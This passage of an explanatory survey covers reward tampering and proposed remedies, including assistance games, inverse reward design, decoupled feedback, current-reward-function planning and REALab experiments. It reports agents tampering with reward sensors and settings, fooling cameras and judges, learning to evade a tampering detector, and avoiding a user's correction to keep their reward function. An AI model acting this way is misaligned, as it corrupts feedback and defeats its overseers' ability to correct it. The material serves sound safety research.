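Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that IRL on its own has two faults. First, if a robot watches someone get coffee every morning and adopts her reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise reward *for her* as it learns what she values. The second fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does her task efficiently, as though nobody were watching, but someone who wanted the robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where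 the spare supplies are, and the robot would ask what the buttons do.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, makes room for this by treating the person and the robot as players in one game. Researchers also call it an *assistance game*. It goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a θ. Both players know the probabilities, but only the human sees θ.
2. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action.
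3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, human's action, robot's action; θ), and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the process repeats.

The robot's policy depends on the states and actions so far. The robot's actions are supposed to increase the reward, but its policy doesn't take a reward reading as input, so the robot has no reading to inflate. Because both players earn the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although neither is written into the rules.

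A small example shows how much teaching can matter. A person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. She goes first and makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do this concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains about 4 on the robot's.

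Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert acting as if alone is not always the best teacher, even when the robot interprets the demonstration as an expert's. They then tested this in a simulated navigation task. A program standing in for the human steered a robot through a grid for half the time, and the robot then tried to collect reward by itself from a random starting place. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, demonstrations designed to teach left the robot with less regret than demonstrations designed to score well. The program went straight to the best spot and stayed there when it was trying to score well, but also visited other good spots when it was teaching. No people took part, so the experiment shows what a human could gain by teaching, but not whether people would teach this way.

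The robot did best when its model of the human had an intermediate β, the parameter for how close to optimal her behaviour is assumed to be. If the model assumed random behaviour, the robot learned nothing from the demonstration. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted exactly the same path, so the human could not show the robot which reward was hers.

Solving these games takes a lot of computation. The known methods for general cooperative games with private information take time that grows doubly exponentially. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information, and the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. It is still a planning problem with a hidden variable, which is hard at any realistic size. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that they can solve exactly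 because the human's goal becomes clear after a single step. In these games, the human chooses between actions that are equally good for the task, and the robot treats the choice as a deliberate hint. They tested the method on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with guarantees of near-optimal play for players who meet repeatedly.

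Those algorithms set the human's policy as well as the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work. Their optimal solution assumes that somebody can program both players, which is clearly infeasible with people.

A more basic objection is that θ may not exist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about *which* utility function a person has from uncertainty about *whether* she has one. If some of her values can't be compared on one scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then watching her can't reveal a correct trade-off between them. The robot's beliefs may still settle on some θ, because its model contains no other possibility. This is a serious problem for a machine that has to weigh liberty against equality, but much less serious for a robot gardener. The objection also applies beyond CIRL, because anyone who speaks of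 a true reward assumes that one exists.

### Why the agent would leave its evidence alone

A general argument explains why covering the camera was a bad move in the garden example. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term *direct learning* for agents that optimise the intended reward and treat whatever the user provides as data about it. CIRL is one of their examples.

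Reward-function tampering happens when an agent changes how its reward function scores the world. In one example, a user wants an agent to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to the goal area of a grid. The reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on a certain tile. The settings start out wrong and reward rocks, but the user corrects them if the agent visits her. An agent that maximises observed reward flips the settings until both are +1, then brings both rocks and diamonds to the goal area.

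A direct learning agent can't gain this way, because flipping a switch doesn't alter what the user wants. It might still have a reason to interfere with the user's data, and here Everitt and colleagues make their Claim 4. The claim is that the only reason such an agent can have for influencing the data is to make them *more* informative about the intended reward. It rests on three assumptions:

- The data are private to the agent, so they don't affect the state of the world directly.
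- The data carry no information about how the world will change, only about the intended reward.
- The reward doesn't depend on the data, so nobody values the feedback for its own sake.

The argument starts from the premise that an agent has a reason to influence something only if it can do so and the change would increase its reward. The privacy assumption and the assumption about what people value together imply that the user's data can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. If the user says "diamonds", for example, the only consequence is that the agent fetches diamonds. The data are therefore useful to the agent only as information, and the remaining assumption implies that they inform it only about the intended reward. Corrupting the data would make the agent's later choices worse.

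In the grid, a direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits her as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would ignore it.

An agent that wants more information may do harm to get it, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user. The designer also has to specify the likelihood, which describes how the data relate to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't check the relation from experience. Real feedback can also break the three assumptions. CIRL already fits the privacy assumption poorly, since a person who waters a plant provides data and changes the garden with the same action.

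Claim 4 covers the reward function and the feedback behind it, but the bucket is a case of input tampering, so the agent must also calculate value from its model of the world, as already proposed for the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues argue that this can work if the agent's observations are accurate at first and can become accurate again later. The model must track how dry the plants are getting while the gardener is in the alcove in order to predict what the gardener will see after stepping out.

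### When the evidence is a reward signal

Rewards, like actions, can be evidence of what a person wants. They are easy for people to give, so a designer might want to keep them while removing the agent's incentive to corrupt them. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats each reward it receives as evidence about the true utility function. They found that this alone doesn't remove the incentive.

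Their example is a chess program that can tamper with its reward sensor. The program gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, u₁, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, u₂, under which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program predicts that if it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at +1, it will be in a lost position with a reading of +1, which is consistent only with u₂. It would then become certain of u₂, so it values the loss at +1. Playing on to the neutral position is worth 0, so the program chooses to lose.

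Everitt and Hutter prove that, after any reward reading, the agent's average estimate of the state's utility equals that reading, so maximising the estimate is the same as maximising reward. They add that the most straightforward form of IRL can be gamed in the same way, since an agent could alter what it sees of the human until the evidence favoured a goal that is easier to satisfy.

Faking evidence gains the chess program something but gained the gardener nothing, because the two use different likelihoods. The gardener took into account that it had staged the scene. The chess program's world model predicts a reading of +1 whatever happens on the board, but its learning rule treats every reading as genuine.

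The repair proposed by Everitt and Hutter makes use of this mismatch. Before taking an action, the agent calculates the probability of each possible reading twice, once from its world model and once from its current beliefs about utility. It may take the action only if the two calculations agree. For losing with a rigged sensor, the world model gives a reading of +1 a probability of 100%, but the beliefs about utility give it only 1/3, so the action is off limits. An honest loss is allowed, but its expected value is

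2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

which is worse than 0, and so the program tries not to lose.

Under this rule, the reading drops out of the agent's objective. The value of an action becomes

sum over states s and utility functions u of P(s | action) × P(u) × u(s),

where P(u) is the agent's belief *before* the reading arrives. The agent can still learn from rewards but can't plan to learn something convenient. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether you have any, but the decision to look shouldn't. Tampering amounts to opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

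They tested the rule in a toy world of 20 states, which combined five situations with four kinds of sensor. The sensor was accurate, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward of −3 or stuck at the highest reward of 3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, an agent with the rule could take only actions that led to accurate sensors.

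The agent first had to work out its beliefs about utility, so the researchers gave it two states in which they guaranteed that the sensor was accurate. This information comes from outside the reward channel, and the No Free Lunch theorem shows that an agent needs information of this kind. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and treating reward as evidence can still fail, as it did in the five-rooms example. The 2016 result does show that the incentive to tamper can disappear without anyone having to list the ways to do it.

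### When the evidence is a written reward

The reward function a designer writes is evidence about what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the function as an observation and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass and doesn't consider that it might encounter lava. Her formula therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the formula literally may drive into the lava.

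The alternative is to assume that Alice tends to write formulas that work well where she tests them:

P(written reward | true reward, test world) is proportional to exp(β × true reward that the written one earns in the test world).

This applies the same Boltzmann model to choosing a formula instead of an action. In a test world without lava, a formula that penalises lava and one that rewards it produce the same behaviour. Alice's formula is therefore equally good evidence for both, and the robot concludes that it knows her views on grass but not on lava.

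The robot also has to account for this uncertainty when it acts, and averaging the possible rewards would hide it. Suppose that each step has a reward of −1, that crossing one cell of lava saves four steps, and that the reward for touching lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses it to avoid the four extra steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible true rewards and choose the route that does best in the worst case. Their robot would go round the lava, because in the worst case touching it has a reward of −10.

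The same caution would settle the garden example even if the robot had no human choice to learn from. If the designer tested the gardener in a garden without an alcove, W and L fit her formula equally well. Watering is worth 3 under both, but the bucket might be worth as little as 1, so a cautious robot waters the plants.

In the experiments, a simulated Alice wrote her reward for maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then faced maps that were 5% lava, and the experiments measured how often it touched the lava. In the easy version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, and it reliably avoided lava. Another version modelled reward gaming with two sensors that always agreed in training. In the new maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed Alice's reward literally could go to the lava, but the cautious one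 headed for the target that both sensors recognised.

The harder versions gave the robots 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava indicator. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which removed the information that the cell was unusual.

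Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this caution, which is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. It would avoid an unfamiliar sprinkler for the same reason that it avoids the bucket. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases. The method also works only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates. If the robot considers only rewards for how things look, W is not among the candidates and cannot make the robot cautious.

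### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The two players share a score, which rises by 1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by 1 for each mistake.

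PPO, a standard algorithm, failed at this. Early in training the assistant mostly guesses wrong and loses points, so it learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change means the task is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

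Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the human's goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The algorithm uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and picks the action that leads to the best ones, much as chess programs do.

It also needs a model of the human for training. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models against the recordings. Models that assumed people choose nearly optimal actions, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality, predicted real actions badly. The Boltzmann-like model finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while the people finished 25%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The researchers settled on a mixture of imitation and planning. These results are a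 reason to be cautious about the likelihood in the bucket example, because the standard formula it uses can be quite wrong about people even in a simple building game.

With the chosen model playing the human, AssistanceZero did far better than assistants trained by imitation:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
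| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

*Results from Laidlaw and colleagues.*

The advantage carried over to real players. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. Players particularly liked that it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

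These results show that the inference can work with a huge number of goals. They don't test whether it prevents gaming, because the observed and true rewards were the same during training. The simulator had the plan and computed the reward from the actual blocks.

This matters for the next step that Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which could see the task, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. For a coding assistant, the judge could be a set of tests that the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hasn't noticed. The team has not tried this. The judge's verdict is again an observed reward, so the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge.

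More recent work applies the game to language models by having them ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that represents the user's possible intentions in ordinary language. The value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do once it has an answer, which is what the gardener calculated when it compared 4.3 with 3.5. REVOIR's calculations rely on a model of how users reply. Because an assistant won't have a perfect model of real users, REVOIR's designers tested it on simulated users who didn't match its model.

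## The case for judging each state from somewhere else

In the five-rooms example, an agent that treated its rewards purely as evidence still ended up in the worst room, because it could learn about a room only by standing in it. Everitt and colleagues, who proved the No Free Lunch theorem, conclude that an agent's protection depends on how feedback reaches it, and that changing what the agent maximises is not enough. The agent should also be able to learn about a state while it is in a different one, where a fault in the first state can't distort the feedback.

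### How badly a careful agent can do

Their Theorem 16 puts a number on the possible loss. Suppose that n states are *risky*, meaning that the designer hasn't ruled out corruption there, and that at most two of them are actually corrupt. For any n of two or more, there is a set of worlds in which an ordinary reward maximiser and an agent that uses rewards only as evidence, roughly as a CIRL agent does, both have a worst-case regret, averaged over a long run, of

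1 − 1/n per step.

The true reward is at most 1 per step, so with ten risky states the agent can lose 0.9 of it. The five rooms are the case n = 5.

Making the agent suspicious of high readings doesn't help. Suppose it distrusts the room that reads 1 and settles in the room that reads 0.8. The same five readings would appear if that room were worth 0.2 and the room reading 0.2 were worth 1, and again only two rooms would be corrupt. Whichever reading the agent prefers, there is a possible world in which the room with that reading is bad. The proof requires the agent's beliefs to favour one room after it has seen them all. An agent that considered several rooms exactly equal could avoid this result, but very few sets of beliefs produce such a tie.

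Adding safe states, where the sensors are guaranteed to be accurate, doesn't help either. The theorem holds however many the designer adds, because an accurate reading in the laboratory covers only the laboratory, and the robot can still get a reading for the shower only in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call a state *self-observing* if its reward can be observed only from that state. If a self-observing state has an inflated reading, the agent will never receive another reading that contradicts it.

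### Decoupled feedback

*Decoupled feedback* removes this restriction. Rₛ(s′) is the reading the agent receives about state s′ while in state s. At each step in s, the agent gets a reading for a randomly chosen s′, or a blank if s′ can't be judged from s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every reading is blank except the one for the agent's current state.

A state *s* is now corrupt if any reading the agent receives while in *s* is wrong, whichever state the reading describes. This definition fits the shower example, where the short circuit would spoil a reading about any room.

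The paper's example has two states, A and B, each worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. It receives the same readings in both states, 0 for A and 1 for B.

| Feedback | Readings received in A | Readings received in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

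*The two-state example by Everitt and colleagues.*

With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, or (0, 1), because any other answer would make the readings wrong in both states, which it knows is impossible. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0), which would also require two faults. B might still be worth 0 if the sensor in B is faulty, or A might be worth 1 if the sensor in A is faulty.

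The example works because the two sets of readings agree. If the agent had received (0, 1) in A and (1, 0) in B, it would know that one state was corrupt but not which, and it would need a third state to find out.

Theorem 19 generalises this. Let q be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can get a reading for each state either

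- from at least one state that the designer has guaranteed to be safe, or
- from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. At most q of the readings can be wrong, so more than q are right, and the right ones all agree. In the five rooms q is 2, so the agent needs readings of each room from five rooms. It has exactly five if it can get readings for all the rooms in every room. Suppose the first room's true reward is 1 and the last room's is 0.2, and both rooms are corrupt. The readings from the other three rooms are all correct, so they form a majority over those from the two corrupt rooms.

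The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Its proof has the agent wander at random, which gives an upper limit on the expected learning time of

4 × D × a²ᴰ × N³ steps,

where N is the number of states, a is the number of actions and D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. For five rooms that are all one step apart, with one action for each room, the limit is 12,500 steps. If the rooms were in a corridor where the agent could only move left or right, it would be 512,000. A sensible explorer would be much faster, but the exponent shows that "finite" can still mean impractical.

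By Theorem 20, under the same conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward has an average regret that falls to zero over time. In Theorem 16, the same agent could lose 0.9 per step. Its goal and reasoning haven't changed, and the improvement comes entirely from where it gets its readings.

### Which kinds of human feedback qualify

Everitt and colleagues use these conditions to rank the ways people can teach an agent. Ordinary reward comes last because each state is judged only from that state itself. Ordinary reward meets the conditions only if no risky state is corrupt.

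CIRL is partly decoupled, because the robot can learn about a state without being in it. When the gardener's owner turns away from the bucket and walks to the tomatoes, the robot learns something about the alcove without entering it. But the robot learns from a person's action mainly about states she could soon reach. If it can observe a state from only a few others, and several of those may be corrupt, it can't count on a majority of them being reliable. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which a robot always misperceives its owner's action in one state and therefore decides to stay there. They concede that they needed a much more elaborate set-up to mislead a CIRL agent than to mislead an ordinary one, so CIRL may be less vulnerable in practice.

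They consider two other sources safer. An agent could learn values from *stories*, including news reports, novels and fairy tales. A story can describe any state, and the agent can hear it almost anywhere, so a state could realistically have more than 2q vantage points. If the agent found a place where it heard only stories about its own greatness, the stories it heard elsewhere would outweigh them. In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. She can do this when the robot is back in the laboratory, which meets the safe-state condition.

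The ranking covers errors in how feedback reaches the agent, but not errors people make before sending it. If every story contains the same prejudice, or the careful evaluator misunderstands what happened, the agent will receive the same wrong answer wherever it is, and a majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say such errors probably need different assumptions. They advise combining sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

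### Tracing the motive to tamper

Theorems 19 and 20 show when an agent can find out the truth, but not whether it would interfere with the feedback if it could. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by a partly overlapping team, uses *causal influence diagrams* to study that question.

These diagrams show what can affect what. A square is one of the agent's decisions, a diamond is a reward, and a circle is anything else that matters. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have a reason to influence X only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions through X to one of its rewards. Such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has a reason to influence X, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

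In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent earns reward for what it brings to the goal area, according to two settings that it can flip. The designer wants the chain to run

action → position of the diamonds → reward,

but the diagram also contains the chain

action → settings → reward.

The second chain is the motive for tampering with the reward function, and a design that removes it removes the motive.

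### Planning with today's reward function

One way to do this is *current-reward-function planning*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Write Θₖ for the settings at step k, and R(s; Θ) for the reward of state s under settings Θ. An ordinary agent tries to maximise

R(sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

and so benefits from changing the later settings. The redesigned agent maximises

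R(sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

It predicts what the world will look like but scores every prediction with the settings it has now.

Suppose the current settings are +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, and there is one of each to carry. An ordinary agent flips the diamond setting and brings both, for a reward of 2 per step. The redesigned agent judges plans by the current settings, under which that same plan earns 1 − 1 = 0 and bringing only the rock earns 1. It therefore has no reason to flip the setting.

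This leaves a complication. If the settings do change, the agent will pursue a different goal tomorrow from the one it is planning for today. It can deal with this in two ways, and the choice matters a great deal:

- A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent takes the change into account. Because a future self with new settings would undo its work, it tries to keep the settings as they are. In the grid, it avoids the user who would correct them, and gathers rocks.
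- A *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent plans as if it would follow today's settings for ever. It has no reason to protect the settings or to change them. In the grid it doesn't avoid the user, who corrects the settings, and it then gathers diamonds as intended.

The second agent does well partly because the user stands on its shortest route. It has no incentive to seek her out, so if she stood in a far corner it would presumably carry on gathering rocks. A direct learning agent would go to her at once, because it has an incentive to get the information. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the two versions according to whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An engineer may also make this choice unknowingly when picking an algorithm. Everitt and colleagues report analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore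 the inconsistency, while some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions it actually takes, tend to consider it.

Another design judges the agent's actions from a hypothetical past. The agent works out what the settings would be if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximises reward under those settings. Its actions can't alter these hypothetical settings, so it gains nothing by flipping a switch. The agent must first learn how the user updates the settings, and it may ignore a real correction that she wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

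### Two designs against the bucket

None of this helps the tomatoes. A gardener that scores the future with today's formula will predict that every plant looks wet from the alcove, apply the formula and get the maximum. The chain that leads to the bucket is

action → what the camera shows → reward,

and current-reward-function planning leaves it in place.

Everitt and colleagues study this in another version of the grid. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can visit a certain tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep it clear, because it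 also needs the camera to find its way around. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent no longer has that reason.

The simplest proposed remedy is a *history-based reward*, which depends on everything the agent has seen and done so far, and so can require a particular route. In the grid, the agent could receive the reward only if it takes one step up and one step right, which pushes the diamond into the goal, and then stops. A suitable history-based reward always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who already knows the right route could program it directly, and a useful reward has to cover success by routes she hasn't thought of.

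The more practical proposal is a *belief-based reward*, which develops the earlier idea of calculating value from the agent's model of the world. It works as follows:

1. The agent learns a model that predicts its future observations from its past observations and actions.
2. The model keeps a compact summary of the past, called a *belief state*. This might be a list of probabilities for each possible state of the garden.
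3. The reward function takes the belief state as its input instead of the camera image.
4. New observations affect the reward only by changing the belief state.

After the gardener has been in the bucket for 20 steps, the camera shows every plant wet, but at the paper's drying rate a good model predicts that only about 54% (0.97²⁰) of the initially wet plants are still wet. A belief-based reward falls as this predicted share falls, so the gardener gets more reward by going back to watering.

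The agent might now tamper with its model instead. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as confidence in state 1 would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. The remedy is again to have the agent ignore such changes when it plans. It then has no incentive to cause them, as long as its reward function stays fixed and its model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

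Two requirements remain. Some possible future observation must reveal whether the task is done, because otherwise the model need not keep track of it. The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that it interprets wrongly. Interpretation is easy when the belief state is a list of probabilities, but in a neural network it may be thousands of unlabelled numbers. Everitt and colleagues say that such beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle", and leave it to future experiments to find out how hard that would be.

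### Feedback stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world that DeepMind researchers built to test tampering by neural networks. An agent collects apples and has no protected channel for its feedback, which exists only as the distance between two blocks on the floor. At each step, the simulator sets the distance by moving one block, and the agent reads it at the next step. The agent can push or carry both blocks. Moving the block that the simulator adjusts spoils one reading, while moving the other spoils every reading from then on.

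In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An agent rewarded in the ordinary way went to the blocks, carried them somewhere else and ignored the apples. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it did somewhat worse than the demonstrator.

### Approving one action while taking another

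The same team used this world to test a form of decoupled feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces reward with *approval*, a score for how good the supervisor thinks an action is, including its later consequences. The agent can therefore choose the action with the highest approval at each step without planning ahead.

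The decoupling comes from drawing two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. It then uses the answer to adjust only the probability of the action it asked about.

To see why this helps, suppose that the agent can pick an apple, with an approval of 1, or push a block, with an approval of 0. Pushing the block also adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, and learns to push. Now suppose it asks about an independently drawn action and pushes the block half the time. The average readings are

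asking about the apple: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

asking about the block: 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Tampering raises both scores equally, so the apple stays ahead by 1 however often the agent pushes the block. Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, each update is then the same as it would be without tampering.

They tested agents on the apple task and counted tampering whenever the true and observed feedback differed by more than a set amount.

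| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

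*Results from Uesato and colleagues. Policy gradient is a method that adjusts action probabilities directly.*

Even the agent with a protected channel disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although doing so gained it nothing. The better of the two decoupled agents disturbed them no more often.

Most of the reduction in tampering came from switching from ordinary reward to approval, which cut it from 78% to 18% or 26%. With approval, the agent doesn't plan ahead, so it tampered only when a block was near its route to the apples. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. It would presumably matter more in a task where the agent always has an opportunity to tamper within reach.

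A designer can instead add a penalty for tampering that a detector catches, but the agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector, another neural network, worked almost perfectly on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

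These results come from two training runs per agent, with a network in place of a human supervisor. The network had already learned the task from the true reward, so its approval was much better than most people could give. A person would also have to judge actions that the agent never carries out. The method's advantages over CIRL are that it needs no model of human behaviour and fits easily into standard algorithms.

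Uesato and colleagues consider their main assumption too strong for many real situations. It requires tampering to raise every score equally, but some actions could raise only their own score. For instance, a personal assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Suppose pushing the block adds 10 only when the agent asks about pushing. If the agent pushes with probability p, the average reading for pushing is 10p, compared with 1 for the apple. The apple's reading is higher when p is below 0.1. Above that, each push makes the next one more likely. The researchers suspect that decoupled approval can still avoid tampering if such actions are rare enough at the start, but they haven't proved it.

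### A one-bit danger signal

A more recent experiment keeps the ordinary reward and adds a separate channel for safety. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, play five of DeepMind's gridworlds, including the boat race but not the tomato garden. After each episode, the model saw its visible reward and a one-bit warning, with no explanation, for each step that had been dangerous. After three episodes, it wrote itself a short list of rules, which it used in the next round.

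In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight ahead traps it permanently in a corner and earns 45 in visible reward but only 35 in true reward. A short detour earns 43 in both. With the warnings, both models typically found the detour by the third round. One set of rules included the distinction that entering the box's cell is dangerous from the north and safe from the west. Without the warnings, both models typically kept pushing the box into the corner.

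The results were weaker in a grid where a supervisor is present only half the time and the agent can take a forbidden shortcut unseen. Gallego reports in the discussion that both models got the best safe score of 41, but Claude's median over three runs in the results table is 25.

Gallego also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe, but this claim needs more caution. After every episode, the models in the comparison group were told "No safety warnings", even when they had done something dangerous, and then asked which actions had triggered warnings. The experiment therefore compares accurate warnings with false reassurance, rather than with no warnings at all. In the boat race, Claude's typical visible reward in this group fell to −5, compared with 10 for a model that never reflected. An agent that loses visible reward as well as true reward has become worse at the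 task rather than gaming it.

False alarms did limited harm. When half of all safe steps also produced a warning, the average true score fell by 15%, though it fell by 59% in the supervisor grid. Gallego didn't test missed warnings but expects them to be worse. Missed warnings are also more relevant to the bucket, where the danger is that everything looks fine.

### Someone has to vouch for the vantage point

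Gallego computes the danger signal from the hidden true reward, and the agent can't alter it, so the designer has supplied what the gardener lacked. Gallego replies that it's easier to recognise a dangerous step than to write down rules for avoiding one, which is often true. A person can tell that a box is stuck without being able to say which approaches are safe, but only if she can see the box.

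The same objection applies to Theorems 19 and 20. Everitt and colleagues point out that the No Free Lunch result returns if the designer can't guarantee any safe states or put a limit on the number of corrupt ones. The agent then can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in the same way, because readings from different states would agree in both.

A limit on corrupt states is also hard to justify if a fault can move. The bucket spoils the view from only one cell because it stays in its alcove, but the fake diamonds on the camera lens move with the agent, so every vantage point is bad once they are in place. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case where the agent's own actions create the corruption, as with a delusion box. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, which is hard to defend when the gardener has a bucket on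 its head and can't see where it is.

Even a safe laboratory may not be enough, because a careful evaluator there can judge the alcove only from a record of what happened in it. If her only record is the robot's own video, she will see a garden full of wet plants. She needs another source of evidence, such as a camera on the garden wall or a walk outside.

Still, every proposal so far depends on something the agent can't check. A value learner needs a model of how people choose, and the standard model did badly in the Minecraft test. A guarantee about a sensor is a smaller assumption, since an engineer can water a plant and check whether the reading is right. But her test covers the sensor only as it was that day, and a capable agent may later find a way to tamper with it.

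## The case for limiting how hard any reward is maximised

Reward learning and decoupled feedback both aim to give the agent a better estimate of the true reward. Some researchers assume that the estimate will still contain errors, and they expect an agent that searches hard for high scores to find the places where the estimate is too high. They therefore propose limiting how hard the agent searches. The designer then doesn't have to know where the errors are, but she does need other information, such as how rare they are or which existing policy she can trust.

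### How much a reward can leave out

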